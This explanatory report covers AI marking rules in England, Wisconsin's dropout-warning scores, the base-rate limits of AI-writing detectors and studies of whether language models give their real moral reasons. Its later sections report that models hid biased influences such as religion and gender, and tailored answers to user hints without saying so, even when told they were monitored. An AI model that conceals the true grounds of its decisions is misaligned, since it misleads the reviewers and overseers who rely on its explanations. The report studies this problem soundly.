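Exam boards in England may not use AI as the only marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explains in its AI policy that its rules require human judgement in marking, and it fears that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make the marks unfair. The legal basis is the definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", quoted in Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*. In slides for school exams staff, Ofqual (2026) adds that the ban covers every component of a qualification, including coursework.

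Boards may use AI to check human marking, and Ofqual encourages research on this. In a January blog post, Ofqual (2026) called AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Boards may also use computers to mark answers by fixed rules that human experts set. Ofqual does not count this as AI.

In the Ofqual working paper *Principles of AI use in marking*, Williamson (2026) explains why the regulator is cautious. A language model may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. It is also a black box. Showing that it usually agrees with human examiners is not enough, because it might reach the same marks by relying on something irrelevant, such as the answer's length. Older marking software that scores chosen features of an answer can be fully interpretable, at least to experts.

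The paper leaves open the future use of AI marking. It accepts that there are principled arguments for it under the right conditions, but calls for separate evidence for each qualification. Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026 and now also emphasises efficiency and economic growth, but its announcement, reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, says that the regulatory approach "remains the same". The European Union, by contrast, has a law that classes AI for grading students as high-risk.

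A language model marking Amina's chemistry paper would at least use her own answers, which the 2020 formula did not, though its stated reasons might not be the ones that produced the mark. Ofqual's ban addresses this danger but would not have prevented the events of 2020. Ofqual defines AI as technology that is both adaptive and autonomous, and warns against confusing it with statistical modelling, so the ban would not cover a fixed formula like the one used in 2020.

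The word "sole" has the same weakness as "alone" in Medicare's rule on predictions, because an examiner could approve the AI's marks without checking them. But if examiners reread every answer properly, the board saves little time. Williamson recognises this tension and calls the amount of human involvement needed for accountability a key question that regulators still have to answer. Ofqual's current position, set out in the education magazine Tes, is that students can legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their exams.

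## Flagging pupils for dropping out or cheating

Schools and universities also use software to flag individual students. A state system in Wisconsin flagged pupils who seemed unlikely to finish high school so that staff could help them. Many universities have used detectors that flag essays apparently written by AI, and a flag can lead to a charge of cheating.

Schools can accept far more mistakes when flagging pupils who might drop out than when accusing students of cheating, because the mistakes do less harm. A pupil who gets tutoring she didn't need loses a few afternoons, while a student wrongly punished for cheating may lose a year or a job. If a school thinks overlooking a future dropout is much worse than offering needless help, it should offer help even when the risk is low. If punishing an innocent student does nine times as much harm as letting a cheat go, a university should punish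 only when it is at least 90 per cent sure the student cheated.

### Wisconsin's warning score

About 6,000 pupils a year were dropping out of Wisconsin's public schools when the state built its Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS. Most left in the last two years of high school, but the signs typically appeared in the middle grades, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The state wanted schools to act before pupils dropped out.

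From 2012, the software used more than 40 items of data about each pupil. These included absences, suspensions, changes of school and state test results from the previous year, as well as the pupil's school and personal facts such as race, gender and family income. The software used machine learning, unlike England's 2020 exam formula. The state trained its models on five earlier year groups whose graduation results it already had.

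The score ran from 0 to 100 and was meant to be the percentage chance that a pupil would graduate on time, within four years of starting high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* explains how the software turned it into a label:

- high risk if score + margin of error < 78.5
- low risk if score − margin of error > 78.5
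- moderate risk otherwise

The margin was about 3 points for nearly everyone, so pupils scoring below roughly 75.5 were labelled high-risk and those above roughly 81.5 low-risk. About 11 per cent of pupils were labelled high-risk and 6 per cent moderate-risk. Taken at face value, helping pupils who score below 78.5 implies that overlooking a dropout is almost four times as bad as offering needless help. But the department chose the threshold to balance the number of pupils in each category, and schools could set their own.

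### Did the flags help anyone?

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores and later graduation records of about 215,000 eighth-graders. Nearly 97 per cent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 per cent of those labelled moderate-risk and just under 70 per cent of those labelled high-risk. If someone picked at random one pupil who graduated on time and one who didn't, the pupil who graduated on time would have the higher score 80 per cent of the time.

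Still, almost seven in ten pupils labelled high-risk graduated on time. That error rate is tolerable if the label is used to offer pupils help, but it would be far too high if the label were used to accuse them.

To find out whether the labels improved pupils' chances, the researchers used regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off. Comparing all flagged pupils with the rest would have been misleading, because the flagged ones were in more trouble to begin with. Suppose two pupils' scores, with the margin added, come to 78.4 and 78.6. The pupils are almost alike, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If pupils just below the cut-off graduate more often than those just above it, the label is probably the reason.

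Among 1,888 pupils within one point of that line, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

After almost a decade, the state had no reliable evidence that its flags raised graduation rates, although the estimates don't show that they failed to. An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the gap between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. The method also can't show how the label affected pupils far below the line, who needed help most.

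Around two-thirds of school districts regularly looked up their scores. The state published a guide and offered training, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the state never told schools what to do about a score or systematically recorded what they did. Of two pupils labelled high-risk, one might have been given a tutor while the other got no help.

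### Knowing the school was nearly enough

Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models, one on all the data and the other only on facts about schools and districts, such as average maths scores and local incomes. They tested both on about 40,000 pupils and looked at the 11 per cent whom each model ranked most at risk. In the full model's group, 39 per cent did not graduate on time, compared with 32 per cent in the school-level model's group.

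The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters for deciding whom to help. If help raises any pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces 50 extra graduates per 1,000 pupils, whichever model selects them. This assumes that help works equally well for both groups. If it instead led one in eight of those who would otherwise not graduate on time to do so, the full model would produce about 49 extra graduates and the school-level model 40.

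School data predict so well because Wisconsin is heavily segregated by income and race. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10 per cent of the state's dropouts. Extra money for those schools could pay for smaller classes and tutors without labelling any child. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news site that investigates technology, that predicting by school or district offers a "much more actionable way" of improving graduation. But struggling pupils in successful schools would be easier to miss.

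### Two ways to count false alarms

In a December 2023 essay for The Markup, Black students described their shock at learning in their third year of high school that the state had been using race to help predict who would drop out. The site's reporters had earlier obtained an internal 2021 analysis in which the department found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white ones.

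Perdomo and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. The scores understated everyone's chances of graduating on time, but more so for white pupils. About 80 per cent of white pupils with a score near 35 did so, as did about 80 per cent of non-white pupils with a score near 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would reach these white pupils first, although both groups were at equal risk.

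Both findings can be true if the department counted the share of graduates whom the system had wrongly flagged. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pupils in each group.

| | White pupils | Black pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Flagged | 50 | 500 |
| Flagged but graduate on time | 35 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 70% | 60% |
| Share of graduates who were flagged | 4% | 40% |

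A flag on a white pupil is more likely to be wrong, but among pupils who go on to graduate, Black pupils are ten times as likely as white pupils to be flagged. If a flag brings useful help, white pupils benefit by getting it at a lower level of risk. If it mainly lowers teachers' expectations, the burden falls overwhelmingly on Black pupils. Nobody can tell which happened in Wisconsin without records of how schools responded to the flags.

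The department withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, said it was evaluating the system's future, and told districts to rely on their own data.

### Why universities want detectors

AI-written work is common even where the rules forbid it. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56 per cent of applicants submitted at least one essay that the detector GPTZero confidently classed as AI-written, although all had signed a statement that they hadn't used AI. A university that ignores this gives an advantage to people who break the rules, and learns less about what its applicants can do.

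Without software, people often rely on a hunch to decide whether an essay was written by AI. Admissions officers judged a sample of essays, half of them probably written by AI. Of those they thought more likely to be AI-written, GPTZero classed about a third as something else. The programme didn't use a detector or systematically look for violations in 2023 and 2024, but applicants with AI-written essays were still admitted less often than similar applicants without them. Readers seem to have penalised essays they suspected, and the applicants had no chance to reply.

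### How a detector turns text into a probability

Many detectors start from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text one word at a time and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If four words have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 64^(1/4), or about 2.8. If the writer replaces the last word with one that has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to about 11. Language models tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability of the words or the length of the sentences varies, because human writing tends to be less even.

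Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing to find patterns that distinguish the two. According to the research group Epoch AI, the commercial detector Pangram works this way and doesn't use perplexity. GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is human-written, AI-written or mixed, and reports the most likely category.

Such a probability is easy to misread. If half the texts used to train or calibrate a detector came from AI, a result of 95 per cent may be right for a set of essays that is also half AI-written, but it would be much too high for a class in which one student in 50 cheats.

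### The base-rate arithmetic

Suppose a university receives 20,000 essays and AI wrote 400 of them, or 2 per cent. If the university's detector catches 85 per cent of those, it correctly flags 340. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, puts its false-positive rate at 0.51 per cent, according to *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, a page by its competitor Pangram. At that rate, the detector also flags about 100 of the 19,600 honest essays. About 23 per cent of the 440 flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector correctly clears 99.5 per cent of honest essays.

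The share of flags that are wrong depends on both the detector and how common cheating is. Throughout the table, the detector is assumed to catch 85 per cent of AI-written essays.

| False-positive rate | 2% of essays by AI | 10% by AI | 50% by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1% of flags wrong | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 0.51% | 23% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 4% | 70% | 30% | 4% |

If AI use is as common in coursework as it was in those applications, the right-hand column is the realistic one and most flags will be correct. But at Turnitin's rate, about 50 honest essays out of 10,000 would still be flagged. A student who hands in 30 essays during her degree would have a 14 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if each essay carried the same independent risk. In practice, students whose style resembles a machine's probably get false flags repeatedly.

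### How accurate are detectors now?

In tests, the best commercial detectors now rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 passages published before ChatGPT existed. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or about 4 per cent, mostly fiction. Even for a detector that flagged none, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent, and the passages were by accomplished writers rather than students. In a larger test, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 scientific abstracts, or 0.02 per cent. Pangram also classed between 27 and 45 per cent of AI-rewritten abstracts as fully human, depending on the field.

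Other products can perform far worse. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) measured false-positive rates from 0.05 to 68.6 per cent across commercial detectors, so it means little to call "AI detectors" reliable or unreliable without naming the product.

Early detectors were badly biased against people writing in a second language. In 2023, seven widely used detectors together misclassified more than half of a set of essays from an English test for non-native speakers, but hardly any essays by American eighth-graders, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). The essays that every detector got wrong had unusually low perplexity, probably because their writers used a smaller range of words.

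Some free detectors still mistake non-native writers' work for AI-generated text. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native writers from an editing company's files. False-positive rates on the manuscripts written before ChatGPT ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Professional human editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', which suggests that they respond partly to how polished the writing is.

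Isley and colleagues found more reassuring results for GPTZero when they studied application essays. It flagged virtually none of the essays written before ChatGPT, and they found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or those who took an English test. This is the most relevant evidence for universities because the essays came from real applicants, but people applying to a competitive master's programme may write better English than many first-year students.

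There is less evidence about other groups. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, found that a detector from 2019 flagged 1.9 per cent of Reddit posts by writers who were probably autistic and 1.5 per cent of other posts. The difference was statistically significant, but we cannot infer much about current products from such an old detector.

A harder problem arises when a student writes her own essay and asks AI to improve the wording. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a language model polish published abstracts. GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent of the results and Pangram 64 to 80 per cent. The researchers then ran AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through a "humanizer", software designed to evade detection, and the detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent. A student who openly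 uses AI to tidy her English may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has it write the whole essay and then uses a humanizer to hide this. The polishing prompt asked for a rewrite, not just corrected grammar, so a spelling check might be flagged less often.

### The Australian Catholic University cases

In *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*, Bergin (2025) reported for the broadcaster ABC that internal documents showed nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct at the Australian Catholic University in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed around a quarter of all referrals, and that it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's detector was the only evidence. If the 6,000 figure is right, the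 university would have dismissed about 1,500 cases. Some of those students may have cheated without leaving proof, and the university would not say how many it had wrongly accused.

A nursing student called Madeleine waited six months for the university to clear her. Meanwhile her transcript read "results withheld", which she believes is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. A paramedic student received a report that marked 84 per cent of an essay as AI-written. When the student asked for more evidence, the university sent a copy of the same essay without the highlighting. Staff also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended.

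Emails and documents seen by the ABC indicate that Australian Catholic University regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone, which is hard to reconcile with Broadley's account of immediate dismissals. Relying on the report alone also went against the university's guidance, in which it told staff that a positive result did not automatically mean misconduct and that they should look for other signs, such as invented references.

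Australian Catholic University (2025) told staff in March that it would turn the detector off, at first as a pilot. Broadley later said that the university regretted the effect on some students, admitted that investigations had been too slow, and pointed to new training on AI for staff and students. Curtin University planned to disable Turnitin's detector from January 2026, according to its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025). The University of Melbourne requires staff to consider additional evidence before they report a student, according to its student magazine, Farrago.

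### What a flagged pupil needs to be told

A pupil whom DEWS labelled high-risk needed to know about the label, which facts had raised concern and what help the school was offering. DEWS provided some of this information by rating attendance, behaviour, changes of school and test results separately. A counsellor could have told her that she had missed more than 20 days of school. Her parents could then have replied that the school had recorded a hospital stay wrongly, or asked for help with transport.

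That conversation would still leave out race and income, which also affected her score. The department said it used such facts to compare pupils with others like them, but a counsellor would have found it hard to tell a girl that her race had contributed to her label. The department also described the score misleadingly, telling schools that pupils with a score of 60 resembled earlier pupils of whom 60 per cent had graduated on time, when the true figure was about 80 per cent or more.

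An accused student needs much more, because she has to answer a charge. She should know exactly what the university thinks she did, since the rules may allow polishing an essay with AI but not drafting one. She also needs to see the evidence, including which detector the university used, which passages it flagged and how often it is wrong about writing like hers. She needs enough time to reply, and she needs to know what kind of reply could clear her.

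Chambers and Kelley point out that a plagiarism checker shows the source a student copied, which she and her tutor can compare with her essay, whereas an AI detector has no source to show. Even a faithful explanation of the detector's result, such as "your word choices were unusually predictable", only describes her style and doesn't prove that she cheated. She can't refute it by finding a mistake, so in practice she has to prove that she wrote her own essay.

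Software that monitors remote exams gives an accused student more definite evidence to respond to. It typically records her through a webcam and flags events such as a long look away from the screen or a second voice in the room. She and the investigator can watch the same footage, and she can explain, for example, that she was looking at a clock. The base-rate problem remains, because many honest students look away, and somebody still has to judge why a student did so.

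For essays, Karr and colleagues recommend treating a score as weak evidence and looking at drafts, revision history, any AI use the student has disclosed and her own explanation of the work. Asking her to explain her argument in person is probably the fairest of these, since she can do it even if she kept no drafts, though a nervous student may do badly. Such interviews also take staff time, which the Australian Catholic University said it lacked. The University of Sydney allows AI in certain assessments, so students don't have to prove that they wrote those without it.

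## Do language models give their real moral reasons?

A language model can write a page of reasons for any answer it gives, unlike the formulas and detectors in earlier sections. Suppose the hospital with one ventilator asks a model which patient should have it. The model might give reasons the family could read, such as the woman's slim chances without the machine, the man's larger gain from it and the years each could expect to live. But these reasons explain the decision only if they actually produced it, and researchers have found ways to test whether they did.

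### How to test a written reason

A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer, working through the problem step by step. Recent "reasoning" models write one automatically. The text can affect the answer, because the model chooses each new word based on everything written so far. But much of the computation happens in the network's internal numbers and never appears as words, so a chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer. Users may not see the whole chain, either. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, notes that companies with closed models tend to show a generated summary instead.

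To test whether a model's explanation is faithful, researchers copy a case, change one fact and compare the results. Suppose the hospital adds a sentence saying that the man once gave it money. If the model now picks him and cites the gift, the decision is bad but the model has disclosed its reason. If it writes only about survival instead, its explanation is unfaithful. The test also works with facts that ought to matter. If the model writes that the man's chances of survival decided the case, halving them should change the answer, or at least the reasons.

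One pair of answers proves little, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. Researchers therefore need hundreds or thousands of pairs.

### One added sentence in a loan application

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, ran this test on seven models from 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. The models decided whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to university. Software read 30 files from each task, proposed facts that might influence a decision, and wrote two versions of each file that differed in one such fact. The researchers called an influence hidden if it pushed decisions in one direction more than chance would and the models cited it in at most 30 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed.

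Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file said the applicant belonged to a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of files with identical finances, the model described the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who read only one of these explanations would have had no reason to suspect that religion mattered.

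In university admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash admitted applicants 4.3 percentage points more often when the file presented them as female, and QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model, did so 6 points more often. Claude Sonnet 4 admitted applicants with white-sounding names 4.6 points less often. The researchers warn that other features of the files may partly explain the direction of these effects.

Models often cited most of the facts the software proposed. In loan decisions, it set aside about 97 per cent of its suggestions for QwQ-32B because the model already cited them often. The figure was almost the same for a related model without reasoning training, so that training hadn't made QwQ-32B more likely to cite such facts. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds so freely that the software found no hidden influences on its admissions decisions. Those backgrounds could still affect its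 decisions, but a reviewer could see this and object.

### Hints in the user's emails

A newer study, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026), tested whether models admit to tailoring an answer to what the user seems to believe. It covered 15 models that anyone can download, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each of 5,000 test cases contained a hint about the user's views. Some hints concerned politics, and others indicated whether the user judged actions by their consequences or by moral rules. The hint appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched. Some hints summarized the user's view plainly, while others were raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

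Answers followed the hint in 43 to 58 per cent of the cases that counted, depending on how it arrived. The researchers then calculated

hidden influence = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those whose chain of thought records the decision to follow it)

If half the answers follow the hint and 40 per cent of those don't disclose it, the rate of hidden influence is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent. In all 15 models, hidden influence was higher when a tool had fetched the hint, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. A hospital assistant that can search a doctor's correspondence could tilt its advice towards views the doctor expressed last year without saying so, and the doctor might then take the agreement as independent support.

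Instructions didn't reliably help. The researchers told the models to name the source of each piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. In seven models, this narrowed the gap in openness between fetched hints and hints in the message, but in four others it widened the gap. In four of the seven models where the gap narrowed, it did so mainly because they became less open about hints in the message. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either.

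Gema and colleagues also measured how much the chain of thought helps a reviewer, using another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, as the reviewer. Given one transcript in which the answer followed the hint and one in which it didn't, GPT-5.6-Luna could tell which was which 71 to 73 per cent of the time. Reading the chain of thought as well as the question and answer improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 percentage points when the hint was in the user's message, and had no clear benefit when a tool had fetched the hint. A weaker reviewer, GPT-4o-mini, gained 2 to 3 points in every condition.

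These levels depend on which language model judges whether each chain of thought admitted to following the hint. A second judge found more admissions than the first in every model tested, but the comparison between messages and fetched material came out the same way with both. The study didn't include closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, so its figures may not apply to them.

### MoReBench marks the working

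Whether a model's reasons are good is a separate question from whether they are faithful. For *MoReBench*, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. In the ventilator case, a model might get +3 for noticing that the woman will almost certainly die without the ventilator, and −3 for advising the hospital to mislead her family.

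The criteria are meant to reward sound reasoning towards either conclusion. To check this, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of a maximum of 1.

A language model then graded the chains of thought that 14 models from 2025 produced on half of the dilemmas. The table shows the percentage of criteria that each of five of these models satisfied, and the average for all 14.

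| Model | Identifies what matters | Reasons clearly | Weighs considerations | Gives helpful advice | Avoids harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 51.5 | 67.6 | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 48.4 | 43.3 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 29.4 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 61.2 | 83.9 |
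| Average of 14 models | 52.7 | 53.6 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 81.1 |

The models were good at avoiding harmful advice but met fewer than half of the criteria for weighing one consideration against another. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, for example, GPT-5-mini's response pointed out that pupils who rely on the tutor may stop thinking for themselves and so play worse in their next tournament, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's response missed this.

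The table does not reliably show which model reasons best, because DeepSeek and Qwen publish their full chain of thought, while the closed models' text may be a summary that leaves out steps. In several families, a smaller model also scored higher than the largest one. The researchers suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, a more capable model's chain of thought may reveal less of its reasoning.

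*MoReBench* doesn't test faithfulness, so a model could list every consideration the experts wanted and still make its choice for some other reason. Models that scored higher on their thinking also didn't clearly score higher on their final answers. The correlation between the two scores was 0.47 after adjusting for length, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and only 0.21 without the adjustment.

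### "Reasoning or Rhetoric?"

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) suspect that models have learned to sound morally mature. They classified more than 600 answers using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the first two stages reason from punishment and self-interest, those at the middle two from other people's expectations and society's rules, and those at the last two from abstract principles such as human rights.

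The 13 models ranged from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. Each responded to six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's dilemma about Heinz, who must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. The researchers asked for a direct answer in some prompts, step-by-step reasoning in others, and an answer in the role of a moral philosopher in the rest.

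They placed 86 per cent of the answers in the top two stages, which account for about 20 per cent of adults. They placed only 10 per cent at stage 4, where about half of adults are. Model size made little difference, and even Ministral 8B, a small model, averaged 5.17. How the question was asked had no statistically significant effect.

The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism". They argue that training rewards answers that mention dignity and rights, so models learn to use these words regardless of what determines their choices. Their evidence is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices more typical of stage 3 or 4. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large models trained to reason, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. Across all the models, reasons and choices still mostly went together, with an association of 0.61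 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The mismatch is weaker evidence than it seems. Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their choices, because someone at any stage can argue for or against stealing the drug, so it is doubtful that a choice has a stage. Language models also did the scoring, and they may give higher scores to answers that mention principles. No human checked the scores. The researchers also didn't change any facts in the dilemmas, so they can't show what caused the choices. Their main result is still useful to anyone reading a model's reasons. If nearly every model writes in this elevated way about nearly every dilemma, the tone is no sign that the model has thought carefully about the case.

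### Steady answers to hard medical questions

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models and 25 American physicians 50 medical dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. Physicians had checked that both options in each case were medically reasonable. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

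The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases neither option got more than 70 per cent of their votes. Each model answered every case ten times. In 82 per cent of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine of the ten times, and it was no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. If 1,000 patients face a choice on which doctors split 55 to 45, and each sees a different doctor, about 550 will hear one recommendation and 450 the other, whereas nearly all will hear the same one if they ask the same model.

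The written explanations do not show this. On average, they mentioned 86 per cent of the values at stake, counting both sides equally. A patient reading such a balanced discussion could easily conclude that the decision was close, even though the model would have recommended the same thing almost every time.

To find out whose values the models resembled, the researchers estimated how much weight each gave to four principles of medical ethics. Most models were no further from the physicians' overall profile than individual physicians were, but GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro were further away. These four gave the patient's own wishes between 6 and 13 per cent of the weight, compared with 44 per cent for the physicians as a group. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the top priority changed for half of the models when other physicians relabelled the values in each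 case. The order of models by distance from the physicians stayed much the same. The physician panel was also a convenience sample, mostly from academic hospitals.

The researchers then tested three of the models on edited versions of the cases. Rewording the sentences about values changed fewer than 9 per cent of decisions, compared with 3 per cent when they repeated the question unedited. Reversing the values in those sentences changed 23 per cent. The decisions therefore depended, as a hospital would want, more on the values described than on the wording.

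Studies of other dilemmas found less stability. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide who was at fault in a conflict, then altered the story. Of the verdicts that changed, 58 per cent reversed whether the narrator was to blame. Retelling the conflict from another point of view also shifted verdicts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that models often overreact to descriptive labels that barely affect people's judgements, and that switching on step-by-step reasoning doesn't fix this. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, warn that a model can state a principle and then violate it when someone reframes the scenario. A hospital should therefore test a model on the same case told from the points of view of a surgeon, a nurse and a relative.

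### Models choosing targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated air wars run with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to strikes on military bases, power stations and hospitals.

Llama 3.1 struck at least one purely civilian target in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. Expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian and dual-use sites also rose, from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall based these death estimates on a few historical attacks of each kind, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting deaths.

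An army that picks one of these models is also picking a tolerance for civilian deaths. The models wrote private reasons for every move, but Drinkall left analysing them for later research, so the study can't show whether a model that bombed a hospital wrote down why. All three models are now old, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. In the Vals test, which used a different task, Claude Opus 5.5 often marked the Minab school as a military target.

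### Closer to the average person

The largest record of public opinion on life-and-death dilemmas is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions of language models with the average of those decisions, mostly using models released in 2024 and 2025. Larger models came closer to the human average:

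distance from the human average ∝ size^(−0.10)

A model ten times as large is about 21 per cent closer (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79), and one about 1,000 times as large is half as far away (2^10 = 1,024). Models that reason at length also came closer, especially small ones.

Takemoto describes this as better alignment, but the average respondent is a questionable standard for a hospital or an army, as a very small model trained on the same experiment shows.

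### A model small enough to open

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) built a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with only 104,000 adjustable numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro has about 15 million times as many. The small model is given the number of doctors, criminals, cats and 20 other kinds of character in each of the two groups that a car might hit. It can't read or write, but it correctly predicted people's choices in 77 per cent of dilemmas it hadn't seen.

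The researchers then measured how much each kind of character affected the choice in 20,000 invented dilemmas. A pregnant woman in a group raised the model's probability of saving that group by 12 percentage points, and a baby's pushchair raised it by 11. A criminal lowered it by 10 points, an old woman by 6 and a homeless person by 4. Few hospitals would want to defend that ranking publicly, but a model that moves closer to the average of these decisions may also move closer to these preferences.

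Goel and colleagues also looked for where in the network each preference arises. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first of its two layers, and the preference for people over animals mainly in the second. Preferences about age and social status were spread across both. The researchers hope engineers could use such a map to remove one bias without retraining the whole model. The map is tentative, because it rests on correlations between the model's attention to characters and its biased choices.

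A more direct test shows how hard it is to trace how a model reaches its moral judgements, even in a tiny network. The researchers identified 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the second layer that seemed to compute the model's moral ranking. Switching them off reduced the model's agreement with that ranking by only 1.2 percentage points, from about 92 per cent. Switching off 45 random neurons had almost no effect, so the identified neurons do contribute, but most of the computation evidently happens elsewhere or can continue without them.

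Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tried a similar method on large models in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*. They used probes, which are simple statistical models that extract information from a network's internal numbers. They found the clearest signs of which ethical theory a model was using at layer 63 of 81 in Llama 3.3 70B, but at layer 17 in Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size. An inspector would therefore have to locate these signs separately in each model. Finding signs of a theory in a layer also doesn't prove that the theory determined the model's answer.

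In the chains of reasoning these models wrote, more than half of the steps used a different ethical theory from the step before, and fewer than a fifth of the chains kept to one theory throughout. Switching can be reasonable, since a doctor may consider both consequences and rights. But the less stable chains were 1.29 times as susceptible to attempts to talk the model into a different answer.

### What a reviewer can do with the reasons

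A reviewer can catch some mistakes without knowing whether the reasons are faithful. If a model writes that a patient has metastatic cancer and the notes say otherwise, someone should look at the case again. Reviewers should also act whenever a model gives an improper reason, such as closeness to the medic's own group, which Kitware's triage system listed as grounds for treating a soldier. The gains that Gema and colleagues measured were small, but they require only some extra reading from a reviewer.

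An explanation that gives no improper reasons is much weaker evidence. As the loan decisions showed, a plausible explanation can leave out the fact that changed the outcome, so an institution shouldn't accept a model's account as proof that a decision was fair. A later section covers how much such explanations sway readers.

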